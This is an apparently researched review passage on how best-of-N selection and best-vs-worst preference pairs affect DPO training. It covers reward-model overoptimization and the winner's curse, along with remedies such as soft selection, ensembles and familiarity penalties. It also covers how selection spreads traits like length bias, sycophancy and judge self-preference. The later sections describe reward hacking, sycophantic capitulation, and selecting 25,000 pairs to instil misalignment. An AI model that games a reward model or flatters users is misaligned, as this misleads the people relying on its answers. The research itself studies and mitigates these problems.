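In a preliminary training experiment, Wan and colleagues built best-vs-worst pairs for seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems. BEACON gave accuracy comparable to fixed batches of 16, and it needed fewer draws as the model became more consistent. However, Wan and colleagues adjusted the reward model's scores for BEACON according to whether the final answer was correct, but used unadjusted scores for the fixed batches. The extra information about correctness may have made up for BEACON's smaller batches.

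### Which prompts deserve more samples?

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* that the hardest prompts contributed the least, although it seems natural to spend more samples on them because good responses are rare. They defined a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten sampled responses, with a lower average meaning a harder prompt, and then built DPO pairs from the best and worst of five responses.

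Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the hardest quarter of prompts raised its length-controlled win rate from 18.1 to 24.2. Training it on random subsets of the same size from the other three quarters raised the rate to 29.5 on average. A Mistral model reached 26.0 with the hardest quarter and 28.6 with the random subsets. Leaving out the hardest quarter gave slightly better results than training on all the prompts, and training on only the easiest 30% also improved performance.

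For the hard prompts, choosing the best of 20 responses instead of five brought no improvement, nor did taking the chosen response from a 70-billion-parameter model. The hard prompts' disadvantage nearly disappeared with a stronger policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 34.3 after training on the hardest prompts and 34.8 after training on the others. Difficulty therefore depends on the model, so prompts that waste samples today may be useful for a later version.

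The measure of difficulty is weak because ordinary reward training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A low average may mean that the reward model gives low scores to all responses to some kinds of prompt, even good ones. Xiao and colleagues compared their ranking with GPT-4o's ratings of difficulty and report agreement in more than 85% of cases.

Difficulty rankings also partly carry over between models, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two models compared. A developer could so reuse an existing ranking to drop prompts before generating any responses. Without one, measuring difficulty takes ten responses per prompt, twice as many as building the pairs.

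### Better selection or fresher data?

Many tests of guided selection both replace an existing dataset with the model's own responses and choose the best and worst of those responses. The RSO experiments roughly separate the two effects. On dialogue, nearly all of the gain came from switching from human-labelled pairs to ordinary pairs of the model's own responses. On summaries, where the gain was much smaller, most of it came from selection.

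In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues concluded that on-policy methods, which sample from the model being trained, generally work better, and Tang and colleagues studied why training on a fixed dataset tends to perform worse. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy data is better depends on the model. They compared UltraFeedback's existing responses, which they call static data, with responses from the model being trained. Both datasets used the same prompts, and the ranking model PairRM labelled both. The table gives length-controlled win rates after one or two rounds of DPO.

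| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from on-policy data as from static data. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained less than half as much from on-policy data as from static data. After one round on static data, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 3.0 from more static data. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, did better with static data throughout.

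Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model first needs diverse responses, because its own samples rarely include anything good. Once it can write good responses, it benefits more from high-quality data. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the static data but less varied. In the first round, these responses added 5.4 points, while static data added 12.7. After a round on static data, they added 8.6. The Llama responses were off-policy for Zephyr but followed the same pattern as Zephyr's own, so quality and diversity seem to explain at least part of the difference.

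Before choosing between the policy's own responses and static ones, a developer can run a simple test that compares two responses from each source on every prompt and counts which source wins more often. Across five models and three starting points for each, the winning source also gave the better DPO result in 14 of 15 cases, although some of the differences were under one point. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but static data improved the model more.

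The test measures only which responses are better, so its success doesn't establish that training has two distinct stages. But it does suggest when guided selection from a model's own samples will help. If most of the model's responses are worse than those in an existing dataset, even the best of a small batch may be no better than the dataset's.

### What developers do

Developers who publish their recipes mostly use small batches. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe the recipe for two Japanese language models released with their training data. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1.0. They scored the responses with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. If several responses tied for the lowest score, they used up to two of them as rejected responses,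 in separate pairs.

They then filtered the pairs by score and relative length. For safety data, they used separate thresholds, requiring the best response to score above 3 out of 5 and beat the worst by at least one point. They also instructed the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the model's reasoning.

Each of the two models had a dataset built from its own responses, with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The filters make the yield hard to predict. On a set of Japanese mathematics problems, the smaller model produced 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort but only 478 at high effort. With more reasoning, it probably solved most problems on all four attempts, which left no difference between responses to learn from.

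Other developers did without a judge instead. The developers of SmolLM3, like those of Olmo 3, paired a large model's responses with a small one's. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the pipelines for the open models Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 did use a judge, which scored several models' responses.

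## When does selection amplify a reward model's errors?

A response can win a batch because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The winner's score therefore tends to be too high, even if the reward model overrates and underrates responses equally often. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. Management researchers also call the effect the optimizer's curse or post-decision surprise, according to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025).

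When a reward model makes errors, selecting the highest-scoring response favors responses whose scores are too high. Whether this also lowers the quality of the selected response depends on the kind of errors.

### Random noise and a rare flaw

Consider again a reward model whose score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest-scoring of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.5 points. On average, half of that comes from quality and half from error, so the selected response is only about 1.25 points better than a typical one.

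A perfect reward model would gain 1.77 from the same batch. The noisy one needs about 100 candidates to match that, so noise wastes a lot of computation, but a larger batch still gives a better winner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

expected quality gain = score gain × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

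Multiplying every score by this fraction, here one half, would make the predictions accurate without changing which response wins.

Now suppose the reward model is perfect except that it gives the top score to responses that falsely claim an expert has checked them. About 1% of responses do this. One of these responses wins whenever a batch of N contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The table assumes that these responses are two standard deviations worse than the average of the others.

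| N | Random noise: winner's score | Random noise: winner's true quality | Rare flaw: chance that a flawed response wins | Rare flaw: winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 87% | −1.36 |

With the rare flaw, quality peaks at around N = 13. At about N = 80 the winners are no better than unselected responses, and in larger batches they are worse. The reward model with this flaw is still about 98% accurate on random pairs, compared with 75% for the noisy reward model. As in the earlier example of invented quotations, accuracy on random pairs doesn't reveal the problem.

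### Why the tail of the errors matters

The two reward models differ in how a response reaches an extreme score. With normal errors, a response that scores 6 usually has both high quality and a large positive error. The chance that quality and error both exceed 3 is about 1,800 times the chance that the error alone exceeds 6. If large errors are more common, so that the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1, most extreme scores come from error alone. An error above 6 then occurs 2.8% of the time, about 185 times as often as quality and error both exceed 3.

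Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A developer might keep only responses that score above a threshold and steadily raise that threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have a light enough tail, the average quality of the kept responses rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, average quality eventually falls back to that of the base distribution.

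The quality of the selected responses doesn't fall any lower in their model, because independent errors favour good and bad responses alike. The rare flaw does more damage because it overrates bad responses.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't guarantee protection against a reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, by giving the most overrated responses slightly more often.

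The reward models examined seemed to have light tails. For example, Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. An automated search found token sequences with higher scores, but the highest-scoring one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model, so no feasible batch of samples would contain it.

That evidence doesn't rule out a rare flaw. To affect selection, a flaw only has to raise the scores of bad responses slightly above the best of the others, which would barely change the overall distribution of scores. Its effect depends mainly on how often the policy produces the flawed responses. At N = 64, a flaw that appears in one response per million is effectively harmless, but if it appears in one per 100, the reward model will select a flawed response in nearly half of all batches.

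### How quality changes as N grows

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models, which then selected the best of N responses, and it also measured the quality of the winners. Quality rose with N and then fell, following the curve

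quality gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(KL divergence)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model used for selection. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 4 nats, or N of about 150, losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or tens of millions of responses. On such a curve, selecting too hard is more likely to lose part of the gain than to make responses worse than average.

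Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves turned down less sharply.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ran a larger version of the experiment with newer models (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to select from up to 8,192 responses, and measured quality with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. At the best number of responses for each reward model, the gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as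 well. On either curve, each tenfold increase in data brings no more improvement than the previous one.

Their theory also implies a limit on how hard it is worth selecting. If quality is normally distributed, the useful KL divergence grows at most with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of about log N, so the useful batch size N grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

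Quality doesn't have to rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues list three other possibilities: it can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem allows all four patterns. They also claim that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If F is a response's score quantile, quality changes with N at the rate

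∫ (slope of quality at F) × F^N × log(1/F) dF

The effect of a larger batch depends most on how response quality changes with score near the 94th percentile of scores for N = 16, and near the 98th for N = 64. A larger batch helps if higher scores still tend to mean better responses near that percentile. If quality rises, falls and rises again as scores increase, the average quality of the response chosen by best-of-N can do the same as N grows.

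### When best-of-N works well

How large N should be depends on both the reward model's errors and the base model's chance of writing a good response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the winner falls short of a better target policy. Apart from constant factors, and for large enough N,

shortfall ≤ R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √N × ε

R is the highest possible quality, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base distribution. C measures coverage as the ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the target policy's responses. The first term reflects the risk that a batch contains no good response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term reflects the reward model's errors and grows with N.

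The √N arises because best-of-N sampling makes no response more than N times as likely, so the average squared error can grow at most N-fold. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model overrates 1% of responses by a full point. Then ε is 0.1, and the second term is 0.4 at N = 16. At N = 100 it reaches 1, the full range of quality, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

With the best choice of N, the shortfall of best-of-N sampling is proportional to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method is proportional to ε. Best-of-N sampling matches the better rate if the target policy doesn't depend on responses that are extremely rare in the base distribution. Questions with right or wrong answers can meet this condition because the target can be the base distribution restricted to correct answers, which raises the probability of each correct answer by the same factor.

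Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that gives each response a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. These linear weights favour extreme scores much less than RSO's exponential weights do. The developer sets the degree of caution separately from the batch size, N, so a larger batch can't push quality below a guaranteed level. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single response, when Phi-3-Mini answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

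| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Linear weights |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 13.1 | 12.4 |

The choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. Linear weights prevented the loss with the OASST reward model but made no clear difference with the two best reward models. The comparison also favours linear weights, because Huang and colleagues used the best setting for that method but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N sampling.

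### When the winner becomes training data

The best-of-N results from Gao, Aouad, Khalaf, Huang and their colleagues don't involve training a policy on the winners. An overrated response chosen at answer time misleads one user, but a policy trained on that response learns to imitate it. If 1% of responses have the flaw, 47% of best-of-64 winners have it, and a policy that learned to match those winners exactly would show it just as often.

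Preference pairs can amplify the flaw further, because the target of DPO on best-of-4 data can be a best-of-31 policy. Only 4% of the chosen responses in that data would have the flaw, but a policy that reached this target would show it in 27% of its responses.

In best-vs-worst pairs, both the chosen and the rejected response can be errors. Suppose another 1% of responses are good but get the lowest score, perhaps because of unusual formatting. The chance that a pair contains at least one error is then 8% at N = 4, 28% at N = 16 and 73% at N = 64. When the rejected response is good, the policy learns to avoid something it does well.

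Experiments that train policies offer less direct evidence. Gao and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, and quality rose and then fell, but those policies learned from the reward rather than from selected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in methods such as DPO that train directly on preference pairs. It used GPT-4 to measure quality, and correcting for response length didn't solve the problem. However, those results show the effect of moving the policy further from the reference, not of selecting from larger batches.

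The studies that trained on selected responses disagree. Xiao and colleagues saw a decline with large batches, while Pace and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did not see one in their tests. This could be because the reward models made serious errors at different rates. A flaw in one response in 1,000 would affect only about 6% of best-of-64 winners.

### Smaller batches and softer selection

Reducing N is the simplest remedy. In the rare-flaw example, going from 64 candidates to 13 raises the winner's average quality from 0.28 to 1.22. But the right N is hard to find and differs between prompts. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates it from a sample of responses that have both reward-model scores and ratings of true quality. They describe this as a one-time calibration, but a developer would probably need to repeat it as training changes the policy's responses.

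Another option is to keep a large batch but select less strictly. Soft best-of-N sampling picks a response at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A larger λ makes selection stricter, as a smaller β does in RSO. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with scores that were misleading only for the top 5% of responses. With the best λ, soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N once batches reached about 50 responses.

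Finding a λ that works for every purpose is harder. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robot-control models, with 75 candidates at a time and again without further training. No single λ was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the reported benefit of soft selection was modest.

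A threshold limits the effect of reward model errors more predictably. If the developer keeps every response in the top quarter of the score distribution, flawed responses become at most four times as common, however many candidates the developer draws. In the rare-flaw example, 4% of the kept responses would be flawed and their average quality would be 1.16, close to the best average for any N. But a threshold improves quality less when the reward model is accurate. With perfect scores, the gain would be 1.27, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64 sampling.

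*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects for each prompt. It uses nearly linear weights when many responses score close to the maximum and moves towards exponential weights when high scores are rare. In tests of selection alone with up to 1,024 candidates, it avoided the decline seen with best-of-N sampling and reached higher quality than linear weights, which stopped improving early.

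The method has to infer the risk from the scores alone, and these don't show which responses the reward model overrates. Its estimates are also noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and developers often sample fewer than that for training data.

### Combining reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, reduces errors that the models don't share. If four models have independent errors, averaging cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. In the random-noise example, the best of 16 would then be 1.58 better than average, compared with 1.25 for one model.

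Averaging the scores of four reward models doesn't remove a flaw that all four share. If only one model has the flaw, the developer can use the lowest of the four scores, which stops responses that this model overrates from being selected. But a good response is then rejected if any one model underrates it.

Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that reward model ensembles can reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Shared errors are a likely reason, since Gao and colleagues note that different reward models are substantially correlated.

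### Penalising unfamiliar responses

If reward models make their worst errors on unusual responses, a developer can lower the scores of those responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly when a response is unlike those it trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score.

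They tested this without training a policy on the selected responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the responses, and OASST, the reward model that did worst in Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test, scored them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
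|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty worked best and nearly eliminated the decline. On the harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, even though the network had trained only on GSM8K responses. The penalty therefore limited the damage from a reward model that was already unreliable on those tasks, but it couldn't make that model useful.

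Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that didn't present its result in the required format. The penalty moved this answer near the bottom of the ranking, and Yu and colleagues think the missing format was the likely reason.

Familiar responses can also be wrong. If the policy makes the same mistake often enough, the network learns to predict it and the penalty shrinks. The penalty also lowers the scores of rare, excellent responses, which large batches are meant to find. A larger network predicted the features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its ability to predict unusual responses too.

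### Why developers need a separate evaluator

A developer can't detect overoptimization from the reward model's scores alone, because the winner's average score rises with N whether or not quality does. In the rare-flaw example, they would see the scores rise steadily while the selected data became worse than average.

Training a second reward model in the same way may not help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a theoretical example, unrelated to language models, in which the winner's curse persists even with unlimited data. The model in the example is too simple to represent the true outcomes, so copies trained on separate data make the same errors. An optimiser can select for these errors even if they average to zero across all cases.

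An evaluator needs information that the selection didn't use. For language models, this can come from people, programs that check answers, or a judge with different weaknesses. A larger reward model, like those used by Gao and Aouad and their colleagues, can expose a smaller one's errors. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't detect cases where the labels differ from what people want.

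The chance of finding a flaw also depends on which responses the evaluator sees. If 1% of responses are flawed, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one. A sample of 20 best-of-4 winners has a 55% chance, and a sample of 20 best-of-64 winners is almost certain to include several. A developer who reads a few dozen winners before training on them can find flaws that are easy to miss in the model's ordinary output.

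## What unintended traits can selected data pass on?

If scoring consistently favours one feature, even slightly, that feature becomes more common among the selected responses, and the model trained on them learns it. Random scoring errors have less effect because they favour different responses in different batches, so most of them cancel out over a dataset.

Suppose half of a model's responses are long and half are short, and length is unrelated to quality. Quality is normally distributed, and the reward model measures it perfectly, except that it adds 0.3 standard deviations to the score of every long response. The table shows the share of long responses in the resulting pairs.

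| Pairs | Long among chosen | Long among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% | 46% |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 4 | 58% | 42% |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 16 | 63% | 37% |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 64 | 67% | 33% |

At N = 16, the winners' average quality falls only from 1.77 to 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but long responses now outnumber short ones by almost two to one. A developer who checked only quality would hardly notice the bonus.

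DPO can push the share of long responses higher. If the rejected responses are fresh draws and β is 0.1, DPO on best-of-16 data targets a best-of-151 policy, which would write long responses about 69% of the time. A real network can go much further, as one did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule for any trait:

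change in the trait's share = N × Cov(trait, F^(N−1))

Here the trait is 1 for responses that have it and 0 for the rest. Selection makes a trait more common if responses with it have a higher average selection multiplier, N × F^(N−1), than responses without it, where F is again the score quantile. In the length example at N = 16, the average multiplier is 1.26 for long responses and 0.74 for short ones.

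With large batches, the multiplier depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking, so a trait can become rarer even if its average score is higher. Suppose half of the responses agree with a user's mistake and score 1. The other half correct the mistake, and 5% of these corrections are excellent and score 3, while the rest score 0. Agreeing responses make up 85% of the winners at N = 4 but only 20% at N = 64, because a batch of 64 usually contains an excellent correction.

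### Length, lists and vague claims

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that reward models might favour: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For 100 prompts per feature, a language model rewrote a response to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites reduces the influence of other changes that rewriting introduces. Three people judged each pair.

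The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so a strong preference isn't necessarily a mistake. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

Language models acting as judges preferred the more agreeable response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of individual pairs.

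Some of these preferences were already present in the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The models therefore tended to favour features that people slightly disliked, which matters more than the ratio Bharadwaj and colleagues give when they describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's.

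### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons using 23 features of the responses. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

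The reward model from Claude 2's training was used to select the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3. Choosing from more responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy: giving answers that fit a user's mistaken belief and repeating a user's mistake. But the same reward model selected less sycophantic responses when a request for truthfulness was placed before the conversation it scored, so selecting by its ordinary scores reduced sycophancy less than it could have.

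In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues used responses from a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. For the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of the best-of-4,096 responses still endorsed the misconception. A selector that always preferred a truthful response would have reduced this to about 25%.

Shapira and colleagues found that whether selection increases sycophancy depends on the prompt. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. In a dataset's average, decreases on some prompts can therefore offset increases on others.

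Human raters don't consistently prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that chosen responses were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but the two often tied, and the size of the difference varied. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, so a developer who removed every agreeable response would also remove good ones.

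One possible source of the bias is that the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. A labeller who shares the mistake in the prompt may prefer a response that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate labellers would reduce sycophancy, but they didn't test this.

### Judges that favour their own writing

A language model acting as a judge may also favour its own text, text in a style similar to its own, or text that resembles its training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the known weaknesses of such judges.

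A judge that favors its own model family affects selection in the same way as a length bonus. Suppose a quarter of the responses in a large pool come from the judge's family, and the judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to their scores. If all the models are equally good, that family supplies about 36% of the best-of-16 winners. The trained policy then learns more of that family's style, and the same judge would overstate the improvement if the developer also used it for evaluation.

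A judge can prefer the candidates closest to its own style even when all of them come from the policy, which rules out favouring one author over another. The risk is greater when a model judges its own outputs. In SPaR, for example, the judge became more lenient than an outside judge towards its own model's revisions, although training may have made it more lenient in general. A judge from an unrelated family avoids direct self-preference, but it can still favour features that many models share, such as vagueness.

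### What the remedies leave in place

Length is the easiest bias to limit because developers can measure it exactly. Capping the length ratio within pairs, as LLM-jp-4 does at 1.5, removes extreme differences, but the policy could still learn that longer is better. For example, every pair would pass if every chosen response were 40% longer than its rejected one. To prevent that, developers would also need to balance how often the chosen response is longer.

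Another option is to correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs of responses, rewrote the rejected response to add an unwanted feature, and kept the chosen response as preferred. Fine-tuning reward models on these pairs lowered their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without reducing their scores on a general benchmark.

The improvement was uneven. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had chosen responses with lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often, so further training against these features overcorrected. Developers therefore need to compare a reward model's preferences with people's before deciding which to weaken.

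Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. Their formula sets the penalty just high enough to stop reinforcement learning from increasing such agreement. Similarly, subtracting 0.3 from the score of every long response would remove the bias in the length example.

This penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a way to recognise false beliefs and agreement with them, which is much harder than counting tokens because a response can endorse a claim by implication. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but didn't test it in training.

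### A preference passed on through numbers

Length and flattery are visible in individual responses, but labels can also pass on a preference that has nothing to do with the text. In March 2026, Magistrali and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continue lists of numbers, five times per prompt. They instructed a second copy of the model to love a particular animal and used its token probabilities to label one list as chosen and another as rejected. They then trained the first copy on these pairs.

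They tested the trained model with multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained one model on choices by a neutral judge and another on the biased judge's pairs with the labels swapped. The table gives the change in preference for the biased judge's animal after DPO, in points relative to the neutral control.

| Labels | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |
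| Biased judge, swapped | −7.87 | −3.73 | −1.07 |

Swapping the labels reversed the direction of the effect for all three animals, though the effect was very small for pandas. This is good evidence that the labels carried the preference. SFT on the chosen lists alone had smaller effects than DPO, with differences of 1.2 to 2.3 points between normal and swapped labels, but it also used only a third as many examples.

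The judge has more influence than Magistrali and colleagues suggest when they describe the labels as carrying one bit per example. Choosing a best and a worst list from five allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits.

The effect was also unreliable with a more ordinary judge that compared two lists and named the one it preferred. When this judge's bias came only from an instruction, the model trained on its labels preferred the target animal more than the swapped model did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. These figures should have been near 50% if the labels carried no preference, so the labels did affect the model, but in the direction opposite to the judge's bias. The experiment shows that a hidden preference can pass through labels, but it doesn't show that a typical judge passes on its preferences this way.

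### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Blank and colleagues found a hidden trait in the preference data for Olmo 3, a tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. They took 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

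Most of the increase came from pairs with one response from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping their labels gave 0.6%. SFT on the chosen responses from the full dataset produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between chosen and rejected responses mattered more than imitation of the chosen ones.

The larger Qwen model was itself 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller one. Across 15 students trained on pairs from different models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Larger models were usually more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect other effects of size. For example, larger models usually follow instructions better, and some of the challenges were instructions, such as one telling the model to correct itself immediately.

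The pairs themselves contained little sign of the problem. Only 11 conversations in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. A language model labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the data would reasonably conclude that it discouraged sycophancy.

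Blank and colleagues compared a model's internal activations to find the pairs most responsible for sycophancy, but removing 60,000 of them failed to reduce it. Pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from a pool of 23 models increased sycophancy less. The researchers recommend using chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy.

### Detecting a trait in 25,000 selected pairs

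Choosing which existing pairs to keep can also introduce a trait into a dataset. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the combined effect of many weak correlations. Almost any pair pushes a model very slightly towards or away from a trait, even if its text is unrelated to that trait. These pushes mostly cancel in a random sample but can add up in a selected one.

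If the average push towards a trait is 2% of the random variation between pairs, the total push over 100 pairs is a fifth of the random variation in the total, which makes it undetectable. Over 25,000 pairs, the total push is more than three times the random variation in the total.

In September 2026, Hu, Koyejo and Potts used this approach in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They scored 740,000 existing preference pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model, then selected 25,000 for sycophancy and another 25,000 for misalignment, meaning harmful intent towards people. They used DPO to train that model and four unrelated ones on each subset. Both traits increased compared with the starting models and with models trained on 25,000 random pairs.

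To detect the trait, Hu and colleagues searched for an instruction that would make the untrained model fit the preference data as well as possible. Another language model read this instruction and made five guesses about what the data would teach. A judge checked whether any guess matched the trait. They ran the search three times for each of the five models and repeated the guessing ten times for each resulting instruction.

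For sycophancy, the guesses included the right trait 62% of the time on average. Every model had at least one search with a success rate of 80% or more, but five of the 15 searches scored 10% or less. Detection of misalignment also worked for most models but was weak for Llama-3.1-8B. On random pairs, the success rate was almost always zero. The main exception was a search that returned an empty instruction. The guesses from it still included sycophancy 40% of the time, probably because sycophancy is a common fault in language models.

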